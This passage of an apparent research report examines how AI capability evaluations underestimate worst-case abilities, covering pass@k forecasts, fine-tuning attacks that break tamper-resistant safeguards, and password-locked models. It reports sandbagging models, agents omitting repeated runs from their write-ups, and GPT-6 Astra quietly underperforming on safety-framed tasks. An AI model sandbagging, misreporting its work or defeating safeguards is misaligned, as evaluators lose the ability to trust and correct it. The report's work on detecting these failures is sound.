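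On HealthBench, by contrast, every model levelled off within the usual budget of 16,000 tokens. AISI's explanation is that extra compute helps most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running code or testing an exploit. Similarly, *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that spending more money raised scores on a set of hacking challenges but made no meaningful difference on a test of defensive security skills.

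By this reasoning, questions about laboratory work should behave more like HealthBench than like hacking, because a model can't run the experiment to check its answer. OpenAI found that extra answers and a majority vote didn't improve its biology scores, which fits this pattern. The pattern wouldn't hold for biological design tasks where software can score the result.

A curve can also flatten because the test has no harder questions left. AISI reports that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded nearly every time on the longest tasks in its hacking set, even with 2.5 million tokens. More compute could hardly have raised those scores, even if the models were capable of harder tasks.

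McFadyen and colleagues warn that weak gains reflect their test procedure and don't rule out larger gains with other tools or software. They deliberately kept the methods simple. They also tested models as the developers had trained them, so the results don't show how much better a model fine-tuned for hacking would do with the same budgets.

The gains from more training and from longer answers don't simply add up. *Budget Internalization* (2026) found that reinforcement learning with a fixed limit on answer length improves accuracy within that limit but reduces later gains from longer answers. An evaluator who trains with short answers to save money, and then finds that longer ones don't help, may be seeing an effect of the training. It is safer to vary the training and answer-length budgets together, with at least one run that is large in both.

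### The 367-attempt estimate

An attacker can make many attempts instead of one long one. Pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts, measures the benefit. If each attempt at a problem independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

OpenAI used pass@k to ask how far retrying alone could take gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues fitted this formula to the scores they had measured:

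pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α).

The exponent α makes later attempts count for less, on the assumption that a model tends to repeat its mistakes. Based on the fitted curve, gpt-oss would need an estimated 367 attempts per challenge to reach 75% on the professional hacking set.

The answer depends heavily on α. If p were 10% and the attempts were independent (α = 1), 14 attempts would be enough to reach 75%. With the same p, it takes an α of about 0.44 to push the number up to 367. (The 10% is invented.)

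The formula also assumes that the model would eventually solve every challenge, because pass@k approaches 100% as k grows. In practice, a model may never solve some problems. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) analysed public data in which a 70-billion-parameter Llama model made 10,000 attempts at each of 140 programming-contest problems. The model failed every attempt on 87 of them. If more than a quarter of the professional hacking challenges were impossible for gpt-oss, it would never reach 75%, and 367 would exaggerate what retrying can do.

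Using a single p for the whole set is another simplification, since some challenges are much harder than others. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows that a spread of difficulty alone can slow the growth of pass@k. The model soon solves the easy problems, and the remaining failures are on problems it has only a tiny chance of solving in each attempt. So α probably reflects the mixture of difficulties as well as any tendency to repeat mistakes. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a more realistic approach, which estimates how success rates vary between problems and calculates pass@k from that distribution.

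Even then, the forecast rests on an assumed distribution of success rates across problems. Suppose a model makes one attempt at each problem and solves 10% of them. It might have a 10% chance on every problem, and so solve nearly all of them within 100 attempts. Or it might always solve a tenth of the problems and never solve the rest, and so stay at 10% however many attempts it made. Singh and Singh prove a general version of this, showing that pooled results from n attempts per problem generally don't determine pass@k for any k larger than n, even if the test has an unlimited number of problems.

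They calculated how much this matters using four of the public datasets. With 16 attempts per problem, the highest failure rate at 1,000 attempts that fitted the results was 1.5 times the lowest in the best case and more than 2,600 times the lowest in the worst. With 64 attempts, the range for the mathematics problems shrank to about 3%. More attempts on the same problems therefore improve a forecast more than adding problems does.

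The figure of 367 attempts is a rough indication that retrying is a slow way to improve gpt-oss. It is too rough to plan around, though none of this shows that it is too high or too low. At $10 an attempt, the average in AISI's tests of other models, 367 attempts would cost about $3,700 per challenge, which is not prohibitive. Wallace and colleagues accept that a well-resourced attacker might manage that many when searching open-source code for weaknesses in private. They expect the need for so many attempts to deter anyone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system, where every failure risks setting off an alarm.

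### Expressing gains as pretraining compute

Scores on different tests are hard to compare, because ten points may be much harder to gain on one test than on another. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) proposes a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. An improvement made after pretraining has a gain of 5 if it raises a model's performance as much as pretraining with five times the compute would have.

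They calculated this for published techniques, some of which are now standard. The table gives costs as shares of the original training compute and as multiples of the original cost of running the model.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | about 0.1% | 1× |
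| Fine-tuning to use a web browser | over 13 on one question-answering test | about 0.01% | 1× |
| A few solved examples in the prompt | over 26 on one language test, less on others | none | 5× to 50× in three examples |
| A second model that picks the best of 100 solutions | over 26 on one mathematics test | about 0.05% | 200× |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned science text | about 5 on science, over 67 on mathematics | about 10% | 1× |

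Epoch AI's summary of the same title gives a typical gain of between 5 and 30. The one-time cost was always below 10% of the pretraining cost and often below 0.1%.

With a further assumption, this unit gives a value for m, the most that an attacker could add to the evaluators' score. Suppose the invented developer knows that scores rise by 8 points for every tenfold increase in pretraining compute. A gain of 5 is then worth 5.6 points and a gain of 20 is worth 10.4, so either alone would leave the model below the threshold, which is 12 points away. If an attacker applied both and the gains multiplied, the total gain would be 100, worth 16 points, which would put the model above the threshold.

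Davidson and colleagues say it is unclear how much several techniques achieve together, or how the gains change as models grow. Their data come from other papers, and they have little confidence in any single figure. Gains can also be very narrow. Training a model to follow instructions improved its scores on instruction-following tests as much as using more than 3,900 times the compute would have, but it didn't improve scores on many other language tests.

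The numbers are also out of date because current models already use tools and reason step by step at release, so an attacker can't get those gains again. The cost finding remains more relevant, because it shows that people who could never afford pretraining may be able to afford an improvement equal to a great deal of it. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend a safety buffer.

### Why equal fine-tuning makes models comparable

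Two models with the same score may differ in how much they can still gain from fine-tuning, because one may already have been trained on the task. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) shows how large the effect of such training can be. It compared 56 pretrained models and found that those trained after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on the GSM8K mathematics test than older models with the same pretraining compute.

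Then they fine-tuned every model on the same data for each test and measured again. The differences shrank to half a point, which could easily be chance. The older models improved a great deal and the newer ones only a little, probably because developers had begun to include material resembling the tests in pretraining, so the newer models had less to learn about the task.

To check this explanation, the researchers recreated the gap using only older models. They fine-tuned one copy of each on the test task, which put those copies ahead by 9 and 22 points. After they fine-tuned both groups further, the lead disappeared again.

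Fine-tuning models equally makes their scores easier to compare because returns diminish. Once every model has trained extensively on the task, small differences in earlier training on it hardly affect the scores, and the remaining gaps mostly reflect pretraining. OpenAI did not do this when it compared a fine-tuned gpt-oss with untuned competing models.

The adjustment also makes forecasting easier. After it, scores followed pretraining compute more closely, and abilities that had seemed to appear suddenly in large models became visible in much smaller ones. A regulator deciding whether to approve the next training run would want such a trend.

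A small amount of fine-tuning is not enough, however. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used about 100,000 examples for the multiple-choice test and 600,000 for mathematics, with three passes through each. By the compute formula in the previous section, the mathematics training would cost only about $830 for a 70-billion-parameter model. But nobody has 600,000 worked examples for most dangerous tasks, and with only a few hundred, differences in earlier training on similar tasks could still determine which model looks more capable.

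### A plateau in one method or in all of them

Khatri and colleagues ran many reinforcement learning methods long enough to estimate where each would level off, and the limits differed. In one case, changing only the numerical precision of the calculations in the model's last layer raised the fitted limit on their mathematics problems from 52% to 61%. Repeated runs of their final method varied by only about 2 points. An evaluator without that fix could have trained far longer and still settled on a ceiling 9 points too low.

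Results at small budgets can also point to the wrong method. When the researchers let the model write answers of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000, it learned more slowly at first but ended up scoring higher. An evaluator choosing between the two limits after a short trial would have picked 14,000, which had the lower ceiling.

If C_i(B) is the best score that method i can reach with budget B, then C\*(B) from the first section is the largest C_i(B) over all methods.

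One method's curve, C_i, can level off while the ceiling, C\*, keeps rising, because a different method can become the best one at a larger budget. Suppose supervised fine-tuning levels off at 60%, and reinforcement learning scores 50% with a small budget but 68% with a large one. The plateau in supervised fine-tuning is real, but the ceiling is at least 68%.

Similar plateaus from several different methods are therefore much better evidence of a model's limit than one long plateau. OpenAI got some evidence of this kind from brief trials of other methods for hacking. Results from Khatri and colleagues are also somewhat encouraging. After they combined their best choices, undoing any one of them usually made little difference to the limit. A larger model also passed the smaller model's level with a sixth of the training compute, so the limit depended partly on the model.

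Evaluators can't include a method in their tests before it exists. When someone invents a better method, C\* rises for every model whose weights are already public, and a measured ceiling that was sound on the day of the test becomes too low.

How often the measured ceiling keeps rising seems to depend on the task. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected scores for about 7,000 models released between 2022 and 2026. For each amount of pretraining compute, they estimated the score that 98% of fine-tuned models stay below, and found that a saturating curve fit these estimates well. They then fitted the curve to models from one period and tested it on models from the next. On four of six benchmarks, which covered science questions, professional knowledge and several kinds of reasoning, the share of newer models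 below the curve was within two percentage points of the intended 98%.

On competition mathematics, the boundary kept rising. The researchers estimate that the best 13-billion-parameter models' score on the hardest problems rose from about 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. Some of that gain may come from pretraining small models for longer, but the boundary also rose at a fixed amount of compute.

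The stable results are reassuring about ordinary progress in fine-tuning but less reassuring about attackers. The periods in the main check lasted only months, although most of the boundaries also held for a further set of models released up to March 2026. By design, 2% of models lie above the boundary, and a worst-case estimate is about those models. The people who trained these models were mostly trying to make useful products, and a group that put all its effort into one dangerous skill might do better than any of them. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that a new kind of training could move the boundary up.

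Falling computing prices have a similar effect even if methods don't improve. If computing becomes ten times cheaper, an attacker with $100,000 can afford the run that used to cost $1 million. That takes the model from 58% to the 70% threshold on the log-linear curve in the invented example.

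## Why do evaluators stop too low?

Most under-elicitation has ordinary causes. Evaluators present the task in a format the model handles badly, train with unsuitable settings, stop too soon, or mark refusals as wrong answers. Poor demonstrations also lower scores, as Greenblatt and colleagues found, and sandbagging can too. Josh Clymer, in his essay for Redwood Research, worries about "more boring failures" than a model interfering with its own training, such as supervised training in which the model learns too little from each example. Most remedies need little compute, but they take skilled people and time, which a developer hoping for a low score has little reason to provide.

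### The same chess game in two formats

In *Fine-tuning is not sufficient for capability elicitation*, Chapman (2024) gave GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chat model, the moves of a chess game so far and asked for the next one. Some prompts gave the moves as a single block of text in standard chess notation. Others put each move in a separate chat message, with the user playing one side and the model the other. Both formats contain the same information. The test positions came from about 6,000 games between people, about 500 between versions of the chess program Stockfish, and about 300 played by OpenAI models.

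Before fine-tuning, the best prompt led to illegal moves in roughly 5% of positions and the worst in a little over 25%. Chapman then fine-tuned a separate copy of the model for each prompt. This removed most of the differences among the single-block prompts, but copies trained move by move still made more illegal moves than copies trained on single-block prompts. Their legal moves were also worse, though this difference was less clear. No fine-tuned copy was as reliable as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a related model that continues text instead of chatting. Without any fine-tuning, that model made illegal moves only 0.1% of the time as White and 0.25% as Black.

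Evaluators who fine-tune in one format assume that any other sensible format would give about the same score. Chapman argues that this is wrong, so a crowd of attackers trying formats at random might beat one careful team. Fabien Roger, who worked on the password-locked models, objected in the comments that longer training might have closed the gap. He also thought the result might be specific to GPT-3.5, which had probably seen a huge amount of chess in one exact notation. The post now has the narrower title Roger suggested, *When fine-tuning fails to elicit GPT-3.5's chess abilities*.

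Roger is right that one model and one game can't support a general rule. But the case is a useful warning, because the move-by-move prompts didn't look obviously different in kind until Chapman started fine-tuning. An evaluator who trained only on those prompts would have had no sign that a better format existed.

A test's format can hide an ability that evaluators could reveal without training the model further. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, examined a Llama model from which other researchers had tried to remove knowledge about biological weapons. On the biology questions in WMDP, the model scored about 25%, the same as guessing, when the software compared the probabilities of the letters A to D. Its score rose above 45% when the same questions used Llama's usual chat format and people or GPT-4o found the answer in the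 model's free text. A later version of the safeguard didn't have this weakness.

Training can also look more effective than it was when a model learns the answer format. In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), a test of AI agents that train other models, training raised one small model's score on medical questions from 23.65% to 38.46%. Part of the gain came from learning to end answers with an option letter, which the untrained model often hadn't done.

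Trying several formats is an easy remedy, and some of it needs no training. Willison (2024) describes later chess experiments in which the blogger Dynomight brought GPT-4o almost up to the level of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. The two most useful tricks were showing the model three examples and having it repeat all the previous moves before choosing the next. But prompting trials alone might not have revealed the difference between Chapman's two formats, so evaluators should fine-tune on at least two quite different formats.

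### One run with one set of settings

Some researchers build safeguards meant to stop fine-tuning from restoring dangerous knowledge. Testing such a safeguard is much like estimating a model's worst-case capabilities, since testers fine-tune the model and report how far its score rises. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) presents a safeguard called TAR as the first to withstand the rigorous testing its designers considered.

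Qi and colleagues ran three of the fine-tuning attacks used by the safeguard's designers five times each with the original code, changing only the random seed, which controls chance elements of training such as the order of the examples. The designers had reported that two of the attacks left the model near 25% on the WMDP biology questions and the third raised it to about 45%. Those figures fell within the range of the new runs, but for each attack, the best of the five runs scored above 60%, close to the model's score before the safeguard was added.

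A single run can miss most of what fine-tuning could recover, as in the small-sample experiments on Qwen3-32B. If 40% of runs succeed, an evaluator who trains once has a 60% chance of failing, but one who trains five times has only an 8% chance of failing every time (0.6 to the fifth power). Luck will slightly inflate the best run's score, so evaluators should pick the run using one set of questions and report its score on another.

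Small changes in settings also mattered. When Qi and colleagues replaced the designers' training software with a widely used standard package, the attacks generally became more reliable. One attack that sometimes failed worked consistently after a modest change to the training schedule.

They found this change by looking at why runs failed. In the failed runs, the model's error rose sharply during the first few steps, which suggested that training had become unstable. A score from such a run is weak evidence of the model's capabilities. Plotting the error during training takes no extra work, but somebody has to look at the plot and recognise the problem.

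### Stopping too soon

*A Few Steps Further* tested whether safeguards still work when the attacker trains for longer. The researchers applied six defences to four open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, then fine-tuned each defended model on harmful answers at three learning rates (a learning rate sets how far each step moves the weights). They tested every model at 21 points over 3,375 steps. An automated judge scored how useful the answers would be to someone making harmful requests, from 0 to 1, and harmfulness is the average of these scores.

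The defended model became more harmful between release and the end of the run in all 72 runs, by an average of 0.372 and a minimum of 0.022. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended model. The table shows four cases at the same learning rate with less uniform results. Capability is average accuracy on 600 ordinary test questions.

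| Defence and model | Harmfulness | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine on Llama-2 | rose from 0.013 to 0.393 | rose from 0.451 to 0.537 |
| CTRAP on Zephyr | rose from 0.028 to 0.521 | fell from 0.574 to 0.501 |
| VAA on Qwen3 | peaked at 0.363, ended at 0.241 | fell from 0.455 to 0.255 |
| VAA on Zephyr | never above 0.069 | fell from 0.425 to 0.378 |

The Qwen3 case shows that the last checkpoint isn't always the worst one. An evaluator who tested only the finished model would have reported 0.241 and missed the peak. VAA on Zephyr is the only defence that held up well against fine-tuning, but the defended model started well below the undefended Zephyr's capability of 0.664, so its users gave up some capability for the protection.

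These experiments measure compliance more than expertise, since a higher harmfulness score mostly shows that the model has started giving useful answers to requests it used to refuse, not that it has learned virology. The researchers also ran each setting only once, and they varied the length of training but not the amount of data, using the same 9,000 examples throughout.

*A Few Steps Further* recommends doubling the number of attack steps and checking that the attack doesn't improve, a test taken from older research on fooling image classifiers and similar systems. Few realistic attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000. When estimating a worst case, an evaluator hasn't finished if doubling the fine-tuning steps again raises the model's score. A score that doesn't rise is weaker evidence that the evaluator has finished, since scores for some abilities stay flat for hundreds of steps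 before they improve.

### Refusals that look like inability

If a model refuses a share r of the questions and answers a share a of the others correctly, a test that marks refusals as wrong gives a score of

(1 − r) × a.

A model that refuses 80% of the questions and gets 60% of the rest right scores 12%. Reporting the refusal rate and the accuracy on answered questions separately would show that refusals lowered the score, but the accuracy could still mislead, because the model may refuse exactly those questions on which its knowledge is most dangerous. If a model refuses every question, as the released gpt-oss did on free-response biology questions, its accuracy is unknown.

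Evaluators can fix this by removing the refusals before testing, which takes little effort. In July 2025, the month before OpenAI published its gpt-oss results, there was little public evidence that developers of open-weight models did so. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), which presents software for testing models with and without safeguards, found nothing in developers' disclosures to suggest that they tested comprehensively after removing safeguards. It also says that Meta generally gave no figures for dangerous capabilities when it evaluated its Llama models.

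Developers of closed models can leave safeguards off during the test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports results without production safeguards on two tests of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100% on one, up from its predecessor's 78.5%, and 42.4% on the other, up from 30.3%. "Without production safeguards" could mean only that OpenAI switched off the filters around the model but kept its trained refusals, so a refusal rate beside each score would make the results easier to trust.

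### Narrow data and simple tools

OpenAI's hacking test of gpt-oss used narrower data and simpler tools than the assumed attacker could afford. It is hard to predict how much a better set-up would have raised the model's score, because a change that makes no difference to one model can hurt another.

*Neurodata Without Boredom* (2026) gives a small example from a harmless field, in which AI agents had to make sense of published neuroscience datasets. Rewriting the prompt after studying how the agents had failed significantly improved their performance, as did switching to newer models. Moving the agents into different software made no significant difference to Anthropic's Opus model but made OpenAI's GPT model worse. An evaluator who runs every model in the same software, which seems fair, may therefore underestimate some of them.

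The rewritten prompt also shows how people usually develop good tools and data. They read the failed attempts, work out what went wrong, change the prompt, tools or training data, and try again. In laboratory biology, they need to know what a competent answer looks like. Each round may take days, and nobody can say in advance how many rounds will be enough.

### Expertise as an input of its own

Compute is the easiest part of an effort budget to count, but the same amount can produce very different amounts of progress depending on who uses it. Suppose four fine-tuning settings matter, each has four plausible values, and the evaluator runs every combination with five random seeds. That takes 4⁴ × 5 = 1,280 runs. An expert who can narrow the search to ten promising combinations needs only 50.

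| | Cost per run | All 1,280 runs | The expert's 50 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7-billion-parameter model | $50 | $64,000 | $2,500 |
| Model of Kimi K3.1 Pro's size | $18,000 | $23 million | $900,000 |

The costs per run are the estimates from the section on removed knowledge, and the rest is invented. An attacker with a seven-figure budget can try everything on the small model without the expert's help, but the same budget covers only the expert's search on the large one. Skill therefore matters more as models grow, unless settings found on a small model also work on a large one.

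The exhaustive search also takes time. At ten hours a run, the small model's 1,280 runs would take about eight days on 64 chips, or about a year and a half on one. Carrying out a reviewer's suggestion that requires new data as well as new runs can easily take longer than the 14 business days that limited METR's advice to OpenAI.

PostTrainBench provides better evidence that know-how matters separately from compute. It gives an AI agent one chip and ten hours to improve a small model on a particular test. *AutoTrainess* (2026) gave agents human experience of training models, packaged as reusable instructions and tools for planning, preparing data, training and evaluation. These agents consistently did better than agents with only a command line, and each part of the package contributed. Because the benchmark holds all agents to the same hardware and time limits, the improvement is mostly due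 to expertise.

Published evaluations include little detail about the labour behind them. Wallace and colleagues describe their attacker's skills and computing budget, and they count the scientists who provided the expert baselines. They don't say how many engineers worked on the fine-tuning, for how many weeks, or how many settings they tried. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.6, it described the testing as its "most extensive evaluation period yet", but readers can't compare that description with an attacker's effort. Taylor and colleagues were more informative about the UK's auditing games. They stated the blue team's allowance in person-hours, so readers can at least ask whether an attacker would spend longer.

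### Can AI agents supply the expertise?

The best agents now train models about as well as an expert recipe does when the methods are known and the goal is narrow. *Singularity-Bench* (2026) had agents train GLM-4.7-Flash, a Chinese open-weight model, and tested the trained models on 173 tasks, 100 of them from a standard software engineering benchmark.

| Who trained the model | Score |
|---|---|
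| Nobody | 38.4% |
| Recipe built by human experts | 53.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 53.3% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 53.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 51.8% |
| Seven open-weight agent set-ups | 39.2% to 44.2% |
| An eighth, using MiniMax M3 | 18.2% |

The three closed agents showed no statistically significant difference from the human recipe, but with so few tasks, a true difference of five points could easily have gone undetected. All eight open-weight set-ups did significantly worse than the recipe, and one badly damaged the model it was meant to improve.

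The untrained models average 7.53 on PostTrainBench. *TrainExplorer* (2026) lists a score of 32.86 for Meta-Train, an agent framework running on the open-weight model GLM-5.2. That is a large gain for ten hours on one chip, though some of it may come from the models learning the answer format, as in the medical example above.

Agents do less well when the goal is broad. In *ParetoRSI-Gym*, three agent systems tried to improve small models across five domains. Claude Code raised scores by an average of 2.3 points and Codex by 0.6, while CheetahClaw lowered them by 0.3. Scores rose in medicine and code but fell in mathematics. The agents also often didn't return their best checkpoint. An attacker usually wants one dangerous skill and wouldn't mind if the model got worse at others, so the results on narrow goals are probably more relevant.

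Agents are also unreliable at writing training data. In *AutoDataBench* (2026), five leading agents tried to write tasks that a particular model would solve between 12.5% and 75% of the time, so that reinforcement learning would have both successes and failures to learn from. They could use the model's record to target its weaknesses, but they couldn't reliably judge how hard a task would be. No agent came first in more than one of the three domains, and Qwen3.8-Max came first in one and scored zero in another. An evaluator who relied on a single agent for data could therefore get very poor results in the domain that mattered.

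When agents do succeed, they can cost far less than researchers. The Indian Express' *AI models are getting better at training other models, Anthropic study finds* describes an August 2026 experiment in which agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed training methods to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour and tried each for about 30 minutes on one chip. Within six hours, on average, the best agent's method outperformed what experienced researchers had proposed. Anthropic estimates that the agents cost roughly $4 an hour and its researchers $150, so six hours of work cost about $24 instead of $900, excluding the chips. The agents could measure their progress on a benchmark, but evaluators in a dangerous field may have to build one first.

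Agents still do worse on whole projects than on their parts. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents succeed at 79% of tasks that involve monitoring training runs but only 35% of those that involve launching them. On research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, their success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Adversarial fine-tuning takes weeks, but an agent has already done something similar in ordinary development, working from a fairly loosely specified prompt, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*.

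AI agents still can't invent a better training method. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Owen and Bye (2026) gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each to devise one. They compared the results with a recent human method that neither agent had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after the researchers accounted for how much Sol's method slowed training and excluded gains that didn't come from it. Fable 5's method didn't help. Newer models that had probably seen the human paper in training did better but still fell short of the human method.

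So agents can help evaluators search among existing methods, but they probably can't yet show how much an undiscovered method would add to a model's capabilities. Progress is fast enough that this could change while a model whose weights are already public is still in use.

The agents' reports were also unreliable. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored higher by chance, and Sol's write-up omitted the repeats. An inflated score at least errs on the side of caution in a worst-case test, but exaggerating how much the agent tried is more dangerous because it would make a shallow search look thorough.

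Agents may stop too low for much the same reason as people. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from AI as Normal Technology, describes a study in which two agents had six days and thousands of dollars. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and never fundamentally changed course. Both also finished with more than half of their budget for AI use unspent, despite encouragement to spend it. Human supervisors can correct this fairly easily by refusing to accept an early finish, but it is harder to catch an agent that does worse work without disclosing it. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of graded items on coding tasks framed as safety research, against about 16% on matched tasks framed as capabilities research, and that the model did not disclose that it was doing worse work.

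For now, agents seem to help evaluators more than attackers. Developers have the strongest closed agents and can let them work on dangerous tasks, while an attacker has to get past a closed agent's safeguards or use a weaker open-weight one. But an attacker can wait until open-weight agents train models as well as today's closed ones do, and those agents will work just as well on weights published years earlier. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* argues that when a model can do the engineering for an attacker, tamper resistance largely comes down to raising the attacker's costs. An evaluator should therefore use the best closed agent available as a stand-in for the agents attackers will be able to download later.

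### Who gains from a low number?

A developer can release a model with fewer safeguards if it scores below the threshold, and the developer usually chooses the format, the settings, when to stop and how to summarise the results. Even an honest developer can underestimate the model's capabilities, because it will naturally check an alarming score for mistakes, such as leaked answers, but has less reason to check whether training became unstable when the score is as low as it hoped.

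The evaluation of the TAR safeguard shows how an honest report can still leave readers with too low an estimate of a model's capabilities. TAR's designers tested 28 attacks and put the average result in their main table. Qi and colleagues point out that 20 of the 28 were variations of one approach on one dataset, and only two were of the most effective kind. The designers reported that those two largely broke the safeguard, but they didn't emphasise this in their claims. If two attacks restore a score of 65% and the other 26 leave it at 25%, the average is about 28%. An attacker would use whichever attack works, so the relevant figure is the maximum, 65%.

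Developers don't always benefit from a low score. OpenAI put Astra's perfect score for writing software exploits in its own announcement, and customers who defend networks may well want a model with that skill. The pressure to produce a low score is probably greatest when a model is close to a threshold, where a few missing points matter most and a higher score could delay the model's release or keep its weights private.

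Outside researchers have better reasons to look for a high score. Qi and colleagues, for instance, had something to publish if they broke TAR. But outsiders often lack access or money. Chapman could fine-tune GPT-3.5 only through OpenAI's paid service, which doesn't show customers how it trains the model. Roger suspected that the service trained only a small adapter, which would have made fine-tuning look weaker than it was, but neither of them could check. Open weights solve that problem, but outsiders' budgets are still small. Qi and colleagues and *A Few Steps Further* both used mainly models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the models that worry governments.

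A developer could correct some of this by giving an outside team access to the weights on the developer's servers, enough chips, and a payment for every point the team adds to the score the developer's own staff reached. The payment would give the team a reason to continue after the staff had stopped.

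## What would show that the evaluators tried hard enough?

A sceptical reader can ask for four kinds of evidence, though nothing can prove that evaluators found the most a model can do: the same procedure works on a model with a known ability, the gains hold on questions the model didn't train on, scores level off under several methods, and another team has tried and failed to beat the result. The first matters most, because without it nobody can tell how much a low score means, but developers rarely report it.

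### A model with a known ability

Evaluators can test their procedure on a model with a deliberately hidden or removed ability and report how much of that ability the procedure recovers. In its guidelines for bringing out a model's capabilities, METR (2024) suggests running the entire evaluation on a password-locked model and confirming that the lock doesn't affect the final score. It didn't think this needed to be a hard requirement at the time.

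Running the entire evaluation matters because a sound method can still fail in practice. In the UK's auditing games, the blue team had a method that would have unlocked Oak's hacking ability but ran out of time to use it. Checking the method alone would have missed this failure, which a test of the team working to its deadline would have caught.

The check is also only as demanding as the model it is run on. Finke and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters to report easy flaws in code and withhold hard ones. They compared it with an ordinary password-locked version, then trained both for 64 steps on everyday chat answers, a kind of training that often removes sandbagging.

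| Share of hard flaws reported | Before chat training | After 64 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Original, honest model | 71% | 32% |
| Password-locked model | 1% | 31% |
| Tougher model | 0% | 3% |

A team that practised on the password-locked model would think its procedure worked, but the same procedure would miss nearly all the hidden capabilities in the tougher model.

The first row also shows that the training damaged the skill while removing the password lock. The locked model recovered only 44% of its hidden ability when measured against the honest model's original 71%, but about 98% when measured against the honest model after the same training. Evaluators therefore need to put an honest model through the same training to tell the two effects apart.

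Damage from removing knowledge can also make fine-tuning appear to recover more of that knowledge than it did. In one case in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), fine-tuning raised a model's accuracy on supposedly removed knowledge by 16.5 points. But the removal had badly damaged the model, and fine-tuning also raised its accuracy on general questions from 26% to 55%. The fine-tuning had partly repaired the whole model rather than restored the removed knowledge. Evaluators can detect this by testing the model's general abilities alongside its dangerous ones.

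### Keeping some questions back

Memorised answers can make a weak procedure look effective, so they are a problem even in a worst-case test, where a raised score may seem harmless. If the training data contain the test answers, a model will seem to recover any ability.

In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) used three unlearning methods to try to remove facts, such as the years of historical events, from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. They then trained the model on 628 questions about some of the facts and tested it on 157 questions about the others. Knowing the year of one event doesn't reveal the year of another, so correct answers had to come from knowledge still in the model rather than from the new training. On facts from pretraining, the model recovered at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached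 after the same training.

That figure is a ratio of accuracies, so it slightly overstates the recovery. If the original model scored 60% on four-option questions, a model that had recovered nothing would still score 25% by guessing, and the ratio would be 42%. As a control, Deeb and Roger trained a model on some randomly generated birthdays and tested it on others it had never been trained on. It scored 31% at most, so the training itself taught it little about the test questions.

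They also taught the model such birthdays by fine-tuning and then tried to remove them. For two of the three unlearning methods, recovery stayed below 35%. A team that tested its procedure only on facts planted this way might wrongly conclude that the procedure was poor, just as an easy password lock might lead it to overrate the procedure. It is safer to test on both a planted ability and one that the model learned in pretraining and that was later removed.

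Low recovery on held-out facts doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. Deeb and Roger point out that a model might store each hidden fact separately, so that unlocking some would leave the others hidden. They tried to build such a model with individually hidden birthdays, but training still raised its accuracy on the hidden ones from 35% to 83%. Natural cases may differ. The design also suits facts better than skills, because it is hard to divide coding into two halves so that practice on one teaches nothing about the other.

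Evaluators should hold back different wordings from training, as well as different questions. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) examined models that seemed to have forgotten certain facts when asked in the wording used for the unlearning. Many still produced the facts when the question was rephrased. But evaluators shouldn't hold back whole kinds of task, because a model like Oak can underperform on the kind that training left out.

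METR's guidelines add two rules that make it harder to get a conveniently low score. Evaluators develop their methods on one set of tasks and report results on another, but if a trivial failure such as a refusal appears in the final test, they still fix it or count the attempt as a success. They also need specific evidence, such as long verbatim quotation of a published solution, and not just a surprisingly high score, before they discard a success as memorised. Otherwise, a developer could dismiss any unwelcome success.

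### Flat curves under several methods

A plateau is more convincing when it persists under both a much larger budget and a different method. Many studies don't test both. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) includes a grading scheme that rates a study with no variation in elicitation as insufficient evidence, and one with reasonable but unsystematic variation as only "proceed with caution".

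Finke and colleagues' tougher model shows how much training may be necessary. It reported at most 14% of the hard flaws through 384 steps of chat training, six times the planned amount, and then 40% at 512 steps. An evaluator who doubled the training from 64 steps to 128 and then to 256 would have had little reason to continue. An evaluator who tested only after a very long run could also have missed the ability, because the model's answers were becoming incoherent by 768 steps. The researchers built this model to resist training, so it is a severe test, but the results are a good reason to test at many points along a long run.

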